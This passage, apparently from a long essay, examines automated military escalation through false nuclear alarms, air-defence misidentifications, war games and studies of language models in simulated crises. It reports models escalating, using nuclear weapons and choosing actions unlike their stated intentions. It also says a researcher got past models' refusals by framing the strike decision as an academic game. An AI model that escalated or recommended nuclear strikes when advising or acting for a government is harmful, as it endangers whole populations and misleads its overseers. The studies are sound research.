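Lindsay also revives an argument from the 1980s, when the United States was planning an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an official panel on the project because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. The programmers would have to guess what the enemy's weapons and decoys looked like, and could not test the system in realistic conditions before a war. Armies normally repair bad software in the field, and Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. In a nuclear war that lasted 30 to 90 minutes, there would be no time for such repairs.

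These are good reasons to doubt that a computer could run a whole war well, but a flash war requires only two programs with rules such as "if missiles come from that hill, fire at the hill". Lindsay accepts that full automation may be feasible when people can specify a decision completely in advance and have enough data to recognise the situation. People could easily specify a retaliation rule completely in advance, but the program applying it could still misidentify the situation.

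Parnas's argument also gives a reason to worry, because software that nobody can test properly may fail in the crisis for which a government bought it. Lindsay expects armed forces to be disappointed with AI and to depend on people more than ever. That would be reassuring if the disappointment came during exercises, but in peacetime a bad retaliation program may never face the event that would expose its faults.

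Lindsay calls automated escalation an important concern but points out that it assumes somebody can build the systems. Ukraine's interceptors fit his view fairly well, since an operator still chooses the target. Whether armies will automate retaliation is still uncertain. His argument makes a war run entirely by machines seem much less likely than a clash between a few badly written rules.

### What would stop the exchange?

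An exchange can grow only until the weapons run out. Suppose each side has 1,000 drones, the first attack uses one, and each side answers with 1.2 times the force it last met. If both sides fire once in each two-second round, they would run out in the seventeenth round, after about half a minute. Launchers also limit the growth, because they could not send off hundreds of drones in a second or two. But a government that relied on the supply of weapons to limit a flash war would lose its whole local force before the exchange stopped.

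Distance is more helpful. If each side waits until a weapon lands before it answers, a round cannot be shorter than the flight there and back. For computers that decide instantly and answer with 1.2 times the force on each side, the times are roughly as follows:

| | One round | Growth to a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles at 900 m/s, 3 km apart | 7 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| Missiles at 900 m/s, 100 km apart | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |
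| Intercontinental missiles, 30 minutes each way | 1 hour | 13 hours |

Suppose leaders need five minutes to find out about an exchange and order their machines to stop. If the two sides' machines were 100 kilometres apart, leaders would act during the second round, while the attacks were still small, but at 3 kilometres they would be too late. Attacks by software on other software could be even faster because they cross any distance in a fraction of a second, although a serious break-in usually takes much longer to prepare.

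These times apply only if both programs wait for weapons to land before firing back. Sensors can often detect a launch within seconds, so a program that responds to launches can fire before the enemy's missiles land. Two such programs, 100 kilometres apart, could empty their launchers at each other before the first missile arrived. Leaders would then have almost two minutes before the first impact, but they could use that time only if they could recall the weapons or destroy them in flight.

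Leaders can also stop the fighting. If A stops retaliating, *a* falls to zero and the exchange ends in the model, whatever B has programmed. A may have to absorb one more attack, which it can withstand if the exchange is still small. To stop, A's leaders must be able to reach their own machines, which jamming or the fighting itself might prevent. They must also be willing to accept the last attack without retaliating, which the leaders in Critch and Tsimerman's story are not.

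These objections make an instant world war look unlikely. Automated escalation is most plausible where opposing forces are close together or connected through computer networks, and where both sides have allowed their machines to counterattack. Even then, the first exchange would probably end within minutes or hours, when people intervened or one side ran out of weapons.

### How could a short clash start a longer war?

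Even a small flash war could leave two governments, A and B, in a much worse position. Suppose both lose most of their coastal drones and radars in one minute. Both coasts are then open to attack until new equipment arrives. If B has reserves nearby and A does not, B's generals can argue for advancing at once, and A's government knows this. Each side now has a new reason to strike first.

The damage could also reach systems used by nuclear forces, because some military computers and satellites may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If an automated counterattack on B's air-defence network also disabled part of its nuclear missile warning system, B's leaders might suspect that A was preparing a nuclear attack. A's leaders might not know what their software had damaged, and would then struggle to give a convincing explanation.

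Neither government could easily establish who started the clash. A's records begin with an enemy drone approaching the coast, and B's begin with A shooting down a harmless drone that had lost its signal. To settle this, each would have to show the other how its software works during a crisis, which could reveal how to defeat it. Politicians on both sides would find it easier to call the clash an enemy attack than to admit that their own rules had helped cause it.

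People would make the decisions that followed, over hours or days. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this kind of escalation, in which automated systems and human decisions affect each other under pressure and with incomplete information. No AI has to decide to start a war. Frightened or angry governments could continue fighting for a year after an exchange between machines that lasted only a minute.

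A clash that destroyed only machines might also go no further, because leaders would have no deaths to avenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off. He said killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The retaliation still needed his order, so he had time to ask how many people would die.

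## How have automated warning and defence systems performed in use?

President Trump had most of a day to decide how to respond to the loss of a drone, but officers watching missile-warning screens and sailors watching radar have usually had a few minutes, and sometimes less than one. Some of them realised that the machine was wrong. Others misread correct data, or trusted a computer that had mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

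### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile raid. Simulated data from a computer test had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent the same picture to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, described what happened next in a report to President Carter that accompanies the White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the alert procedures. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there had noticed that this data didn't match NORAD's display, which showed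 more than 200 missiles fired from submarines. The radars that should have detected those missiles were working normally and had found none.

Brown wrote that officers dismissed the warning in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. He also wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. But ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

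Seven months later, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused more false warnings. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs them minute by minute. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed 2 missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. The chip was randomly inserting the number 2 into a routine message that should have reported zero missiles.

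Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible sequence, and different posts were receiving different numbers. They concluded that the electronics had failed but that "the human part correctly evaluated" the information.

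Podvig is less impressed, concluding that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Although the officers thought the warning was false, they called a higher-level emergency conference, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. On 6 June, the false missiles reappeared while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon ended its conference. The officers were following checklists that had no option for distrusting the display.

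Starting the engines was a reasonable precaution the first time, since it was easy to reverse and a real attack could have destroyed the bombers on the ground. It is harder to justify on 6 June, when the officers had good reason to suspect the computer. SAC later told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The computer reported an American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana caused the false alarm by reflecting sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The satellite, the base and the sun were in line at that moment. Soviet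 radars could not check the warning until any missiles had risen above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before they landed.

Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported the alarm as false. He later said he had been "only 50/50", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* describes him as keeping the warning from his superiors, when Soviet protocol would have been to retaliate. But the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and several higher headquarters would have examined this one. Soviet forces also planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating, so their leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but he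 was probably not the last safeguard against a nuclear war. He rejected the alarm because of what he knew about how wars start, which the satellite's software did not take into account.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, an airliner on a half-hour flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed inside a civilian air corridor. The airliner was transmitting a civilian identification code, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), an account from an American archive of diplomatic history.

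The crew nevertheless took the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack them, and nobody on the aircraft answered their radio calls. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He ordered two missiles fired when the airliner was nine miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. All 290 people on board died.

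The official inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that stress might have led the Vincennes's crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so a sailor had to read it from a smaller display and notice whether the numbers were rising or falling. The crew also knew about the Stark, an American frigate that had failed to defend itself against two Iraqi missiles a year earlier. Its Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. Another American warship nearby, the Sides, was tracking the same airliner, and its captain decided the plane was not a threat.

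The Pentagon's first account repeated the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, said that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Navy punished nobody. It planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

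Whether a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner depends on the rules it was given. Its data would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, so it would have held fire if its rules had treated only descending aircraft as threats. But an officer could just as easily have written a rule against any aircraft that came from Bandar Abbas, flew towards the ship and did not respond to the ship's warnings, and the airliner would have fitted that rule.

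### Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission, and its computer misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile because of the way it was flying. The crew checked for the coded radio reply that identifies a friendly aircraft and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

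A British board of inquiry found several causes. The programmers had based the computer's definition of an anti-radar missile on weapons from all over the world, so it was much too broad for a war against Iraq. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder for them to check with the rest of the air-defence network.

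On 2 April another Patriot unit detected a ballistic missile that did not exist and shot down an American Navy fighter, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready in case they needed to fire. But the system was on automatic, so it fired once the launchers were ready, which the officer had not intended.

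The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that it had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, almost certainly destroying all of them. Its other two engagements were against allied aircraft. Two in eleven is a terrible proportion, but the board also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties over an area with 60 Patriot units. Batteries must have detected friendly aircraft and not fired a huge number of times.

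### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, and its air-defence crews expected the United States to hit back. A few hours later, one crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the crew did not realign their short-range missile launcher with north after moving it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without permission about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, then fired again.

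Iran denied responsibility for three days, and the account of the misaligned launcher comes from its government, whose forces fired the missiles. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, called that account incomplete. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down the airliner. It blamed the crew and also senior Iranian officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners while they waited for an American attack.

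The crew were supposed to get permission from their superiors before firing, but the operator received no answer and fired without it. If the launcher had required a code from the command centre, the communication failure would have prevented him from shooting down the airliner. But the same lock would have prevented the crew from firing in a real attack if the enemy had jammed their radio.

### Misidentifications since 2024

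In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, on patrol in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an unidentified drone. The drone was an American Reaper, and it survived only because both missiles malfunctioned.

That December an American cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down a Navy fighter that was about to land on the aircraft carrier the cruiser was escorting. Both airmen ejected safely. A second missile narrowly missed another fighter. The cruiser's crew had spent hours dealing with attacks from Yemen and mistook the fighters for anti-ship missiles. Navy investigators blamed poor training, among other things, and criticised the captain's decision to fire.

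Three days after the Gettysburg incident, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack when something exploded near it. The jet crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to the aircraft. Russia has not published enough about the missile battery to show how much of the firing decision the crew left to the computer.

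### Why did people catch some errors and miss others?

Most of these accidents had more than one cause. The table sorts them by type.

| | Sensor or computer error | Misread data | Bad rules or procedures | Lost communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data on live screens | | Testing on the live system | |
| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip | | Alerts continued after officers doubted them | |
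| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Reflected sunlight | | | |
| Vincennes, 1988 | | Climbing airliner read as descending | | No answer to radio calls |
| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classified as a missile | | Definition of a threat too broad | Battery poorly connected to the network |
| US Navy fighter, 2003 | Missile that did not exist | | Launchers readied while on automatic | |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Launcher misaligned | Airliner taken for an attacker | Airspace left open | No answer from command |
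| Gettysburg, 2024 | | Fighters taken for missiles | Poor training | |

The people who stopped the nuclear alarms in 1979 and 1980 had several minutes and a separate set of sensors, so they could check one machine against another. Their computers were no better than those of the Patriot crews. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had a second check, the coded radio reply, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter sends no reply and can be mistaken for an enemy.

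Crews also accept weaker evidence of an attack when they expect one, as Schelling's nervous burglar does. The Vincennes was already fighting, the Iranian operator was waiting for American missiles, and the Gettysburg had been under attack that night. Crews in these situations are sometimes right to accept weaker evidence, but expecting an attack also makes an ordinary aircraft look hostile. Petrov is a partial exception, because although relations between the superpowers were very bad in September 1983, his bunker was not under attack.

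In these cases, putting an officer between the computer and the launcher helped when the officer had different information and some time to use it. His approval added little when he had only the computer's classification and a minute to decide. On the Vincennes, his staff introduced an error that the computer had not made. These cases don't show whether people are generally better or worse judges than machines.

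People are also much better placed to catch a false alarm than to notice a missing one. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours. A small rounding error in its clock had grown until the computer was searching the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Iraqi missile. The operators had no false target on their screens to question, the battery never fired, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers.

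### How often do automated defences work?

Automated defences have saved lives. In January 2024 a Phalanx gun on the American destroyer Gravely shot down a missile from Yemen about a mile from the ship, after it had got past the outer defences. Israel's military usually says that Iron Dome stops around 90% of the rockets it tries to intercept, a figure that excludes the rockets it is designed to let through.

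Most interception figures come from the forces that own the defences, and independent checks can change them a lot. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot had succeeded against around 80% of the missiles it engaged in Saudi Arabia. The following year, GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot's engagements. The Army had not collected enough evidence to show how many of the other 91% succeeded. Ukraine's figures for drone interceptions have the same weakness, because outsiders can seldom match each claim to wreckage.

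A successful defence can also make it easier for a government not to retaliate. In April 2024 Iran sent more than 300 drones and missiles towards Israel. Israel's military said that it and its allies had stopped 99% of them, with aircraft shooting down many of them alongside missile batteries. President Biden reportedly urged Israel to treat the result as a victory. Israel answered with a small strike on an air-defence site near Isfahan. In October Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, dozens of which got through, and Israel replied with a much larger attack on Iranian air defences and missile factories.

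The comparison fits the idea that interception reduces the pressure to retaliate, but Israel had other reasons to respond more strongly in October. The October attack was Iran's second direct one, and by then Israel was also fighting a larger war in Lebanon. The evidence from Gaza is mixed too. Israeli officials credited Iron Dome with giving them time to negotiate a ceasefire in November 2012 instead of invading. In July 2014 Iron Dome was again stopping most of the rockets it engaged, but Israel invaded anyway, mainly to destroy tunnels, which Iron Dome does not defend against.

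### What is missing from the record?

The public hears about a false alarm when aircraft take off or somebody leaks the story. Hart and Goldwater learned that NORAD's computers and communications equipment might produce false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of these incidents before June 1980. An alert on 28 May 1980, which had the same cause as the two in June, became public only when the National Security Archive published a memorandum about it in 2012. Details of the famous cases are also uncertain. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly received a telephone call at three in the morning about a Soviet attack. The Archive dated the call to November 1979, while Podvig connects it with the alarm of 3 June 1980.

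Correct human decisions are even harder to count. When an operator recognises an airliner and holds fire, there is no wreckage to investigate and usually no report. Without a count of these decisions, nobody can work out how often people or machines make mistakes.

The number of serious nuclear alarms is also too small to prove that the safeguards are reliable. Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about missile-warning data. Officers went to the next stage, which brings in senior commanders, only four times. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes one of these alarms, which began on 3 October 1979 when a radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

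If officers had a 14% chance of making a disastrous mistake at each such alarm, they would still have about a 5% chance of correctly rejecting 20 in a row. A perfect record over 20 alarms would therefore be weak evidence that the risk is much below 14%, and the easy cases in the thousands of routine conferences add little to it.

There is no publicly known case of two enemies' automated systems escalating a fight against each other. The closest recorded incident was between friendly forces. On 24 March 2003, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar in Iraq locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's warning equipment reported a hostile radar, and the pilot fired a missile that homed in on it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, and the Patriot did not fire back.

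## What do war games and experiments show about escalation?

Nobody has recorded two enemies' automated forces escalating a fight, so researchers have looked for evidence in war games, surveys and simulations. Discussions of this research often conflate three questions: whether machines escalate when they make the decisions, whether people escalate more when machines do the fighting, and whether speed itself causes escalation. Researchers have tested the question about speed least, although it matters most for push-button war.

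### Does losing a drone provoke less than losing a crew?

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The contrast suggests that governments retaliate less for lost drones, but two real incidents differ in many ways. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) built a war game that varied only the type of aircraft.

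He recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams, which acted as planning staff for an American commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

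All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that had lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights. One officer joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and his team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on one of the other teams said, "The gloves are off." Two of those three teams also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

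Only seven teams played, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three with crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. The game is much less useful for estimating the size of the effect. It also had only one side, so Katunia never responded, and the players were all from the American military, whereas civilian leaders often make the final decision.

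Price probably doesn't explain the result, although a Predator cost about $4 million and an MC-12 about $17 million. One player suggested that Katunia was helping the United States retire its older drones, but the teams that lost a crew never mentioned the cost of the aircraft.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. Some read about a drone, and others about a pilot who was killed, captured or rescued. On average, the officers chose milder responses for the drone, even compared with cases where the pilot survived, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

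These results give some reason to doubt that losing a single robot would start a war. But a flash war could destroy hundreds of machines rather than one old Predator. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response, particularly if they made it hard for a state to continue its operations.

The restraint in his games also depended on people choosing the response. A program with a rule to retaliate for any lost aircraft would respond the same way to the loss of the Predator and the MC-12 unless its programmers had distinguished between them. A government that automated its retaliation could therefore lose one of the main advantages of fighting with machines, which is that losing one need not lead to retaliation.

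### Do machines make it easier to start fighting?

Leaders have less reason to hold back a drone if they expect its loss to cause little trouble. In an earlier summary of his research, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make states use force more often but help to limit escalation afterwards. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he describes drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government can send a drone where it would not risk a pilot, and its enemy can shoot the drone down without expecting a war.

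The enemy may also shoot more often for this reason. In another of his war games, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to attack a rival's drones when they thought retaliation was unlikely.

These effects could cancel out. Suppose a country makes 100 crewed reconnaissance flights a year, its rival shoots down 2% of them, and each loss has a 90% chance of leading to strikes. That comes to 1.8 rounds of strikes a year. With drones, the chance of strikes after each loss might fall to 10%. But if the country flew 300 drone missions a year and its rival shot down 6% of them, it would lose 18 drones and there would still be 1.8 rounds of strikes.

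These figures are invented. The games give some evidence that retaliation falls, but they don't show how many more flights or attacks there would be, so they can't show whether drones make war less likely overall.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a mathematical model to study the decision to begin a war in a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each adds only slightly to the incentive to attack.

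A much simpler calculation than the dissertation's shows how this might work. Suppose a government values control of a small neighbour at 100, thinks it has a 40% chance of winning a war, and expects the war to cost 50. The average gain is 40, which is less than the cost, so the government stays at peace. If robots cut the cost to 35, attacking becomes worthwhile. But if the neighbour or its allies also buy robots and reduce the chance of success to 30%, the average gain falls to 30 and attacking is no longer worthwhile. The dissertation similarly recommends that the United States improve its chance of success and make mobilisation cheaper, so that its promises to defend other countries are more believable.

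This kind of research can show that an argument is consistent, but the answer depends on the gains and losses the researcher assumes. The dissertation also tested Russian public opinion and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence that robots would not make a war much more popular, at least in Russia and in the dissertation's scenario.

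### What happened when people commanded autonomous weapons?

Lin-Greenberg's Predator had a remote pilot, and his players never had to decide how much autonomy to give a machine. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND game that came closer to push-button war. In a crisis set in East Asia, players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons and chose how much these weapons could do without approval. Some players changed the settings to show the other side that they were serious. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

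This outcome fits the flash-war argument, but it is weak evidence for it. The game was exploratory, and there was no comparison game in which the same players faced the same crisis with slower machines. The people running such a game also have to decide what imaginary weapons would do, so their expectations can influence the result. Wong and colleagues recommended more war games, and research on whether particular new weapons and ways of using them would cause escalation.

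Using the settings as a signal, as the players did, may not work against software. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, points out that in future people may have to deter machines and machines may have to deter one another. A threat works on a person who can imagine the consequences of ignoring it, but a program responds only to signs its programmers specified or patterns it learned in training. If one country set its weapons to automatic as a warning, the other's software might miss the change or classify it as preparation for an attack.

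### Do language models choose escalation?

Since 2024, several researchers have replaced the human players in war games with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These experiments show what a model chooses when asked to act as a leader or adviser, which is only one of the ways AI might affect a decision to go to war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes between systems that advise human leaders and automated self-defence, in which a government effectively delegates the start of a war to a machine. A flash war would come from automated self-defence, which could use programs much simpler than a language model.

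#### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models, including GPT-4, act as the governments of invented countries. Most of the models escalated. Some began arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The experiment drew attention to the risk, but the scenarios were simple and the models are now several generations old.

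It also lacked a comparison with people. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear weapons as an option. Jensen and colleagues report that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. A government should therefore not assume that a model will give the same advice as its own staff. But these too were early models, and the study covers only one kind of crisis.

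#### Payne's nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other, with a total of 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed countries that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, stated an intended action, and then chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time and could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

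In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all choices. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, its opponent reduced its own level of force only 25% of the time.

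All-out nuclear war happened in three cases, and a model deliberately chose it in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the simulation randomly escalated it. Payne included these "accidents" to represent technical failures and unauthorised actions. When a model chose a nuclear action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more forceful one, and the opponent did not learn that this was an accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the simulation turned them into a full nuclear exchange.

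The rules of the game partly explain these results. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to take more forceful action than its opponent. Unlike the model, real leaders would also have to live in their country after the war. Wiener had a similar worry about a machine that wins its war games on points.

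No people played Payne's game, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games from the Cold War found that experienced players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but those games had different rules from Payne's.

#### How stable are the models' choices?

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on many more questions. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's role, asked every question five times with the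 options in random order, and collected 380,560 answers.

The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. A model that picked at random would have chosen a nuclear option 40% of the time, since two of the five options were nuclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

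These results are much less alarming than Payne's, although the two studies can't really contradict each other. Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single recommendation, with no opponent and no reward for winning. Payne's models played for many turns and could fall behind. A model that seems cautious when it answers one question might still escalate in a long contest.

The answers also varied between runs, and all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. This is a problem for Payne's study, because he had 21 games spread over seven scenarios and could not check how often the same match would end differently. It would also be a problem for any officer who asked a model for advice once and assumed it would give the same answer again.

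Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between countries could reflect real differences in their situations, but the differences could also come from what people have written about North Korea.

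Even the language of the question can change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a ten-round game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were always the same, so any difference came from the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

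In Touchent's game, a player who launched nuclear weapons destroyed the opponent and won at once, which again made a nuclear strike look attractive. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about launching a strike, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The results may partly reflect how models behave when nothing real appears to be at stake.

Payne expected new versions to replace his models quickly. Jensen and colleagues tested some newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, along with GPT-5.2, but these have successors too. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what any particular model would do now. Several generations of models have been sensitive to wording and repetition, so it seems safer to assume that newer ones are too until someone tests them.

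### Does speed itself cause escalation?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the common argument that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause accidental escalation. RAND's 2020 game is the most relevant of the experiments described here, but its players faced machines that were both fast and autonomous. The players might have lost control of slow autonomous weapons too.

Some of Payne's war games had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games against other models.

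But the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time the model had to think about each move. A player that is losing on the last turn has nothing to gain by waiting, even if it has a week to think. The deadline games also used different stories, including one about a feared first strike and another about the survival of a regime. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

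Lin-Greenberg's games can't answer the question either, because every team had the same 30 minutes.

#### An experiment that would test it

A better experiment would give military officers the same crisis and vary only the time they had to respond. Everyone would read the background first, so that officers with less time did not also know less. They would then see a report that an enemy had shot down a patrol drone and switched on its radars. One group would have 2 minutes to choose a response and the other 20, and neither would receive new information while deciding. If an officer in either group failed to answer, nothing would happen. Otherwise, the researchers might be measuring the effect of a machine that fires by default rather than the effect of time pressure.

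An experiment would need about 90 officers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who ordered strikes. That is feasible, since Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158. If teams made the decisions, as they usually do in a real headquarters, it would need about 90 teams per group, far more than his seven.

Researchers could test language models in the same way, by repeating the questions from Jensen and colleagues with different limits on how much reasoning a model may write before it answers. This would show whether shorter deliberation makes a model more aggressive, but not how a hurried officer would behave.

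A direct test of flash war would need two simulated forces that retaliate by fixed rules while officers watch and can order a stop. Each round of attacks would last two seconds in one version and five minutes in the other. Because the rules would be identical, any difference in the final damage would come from the officers' chance to intervene.

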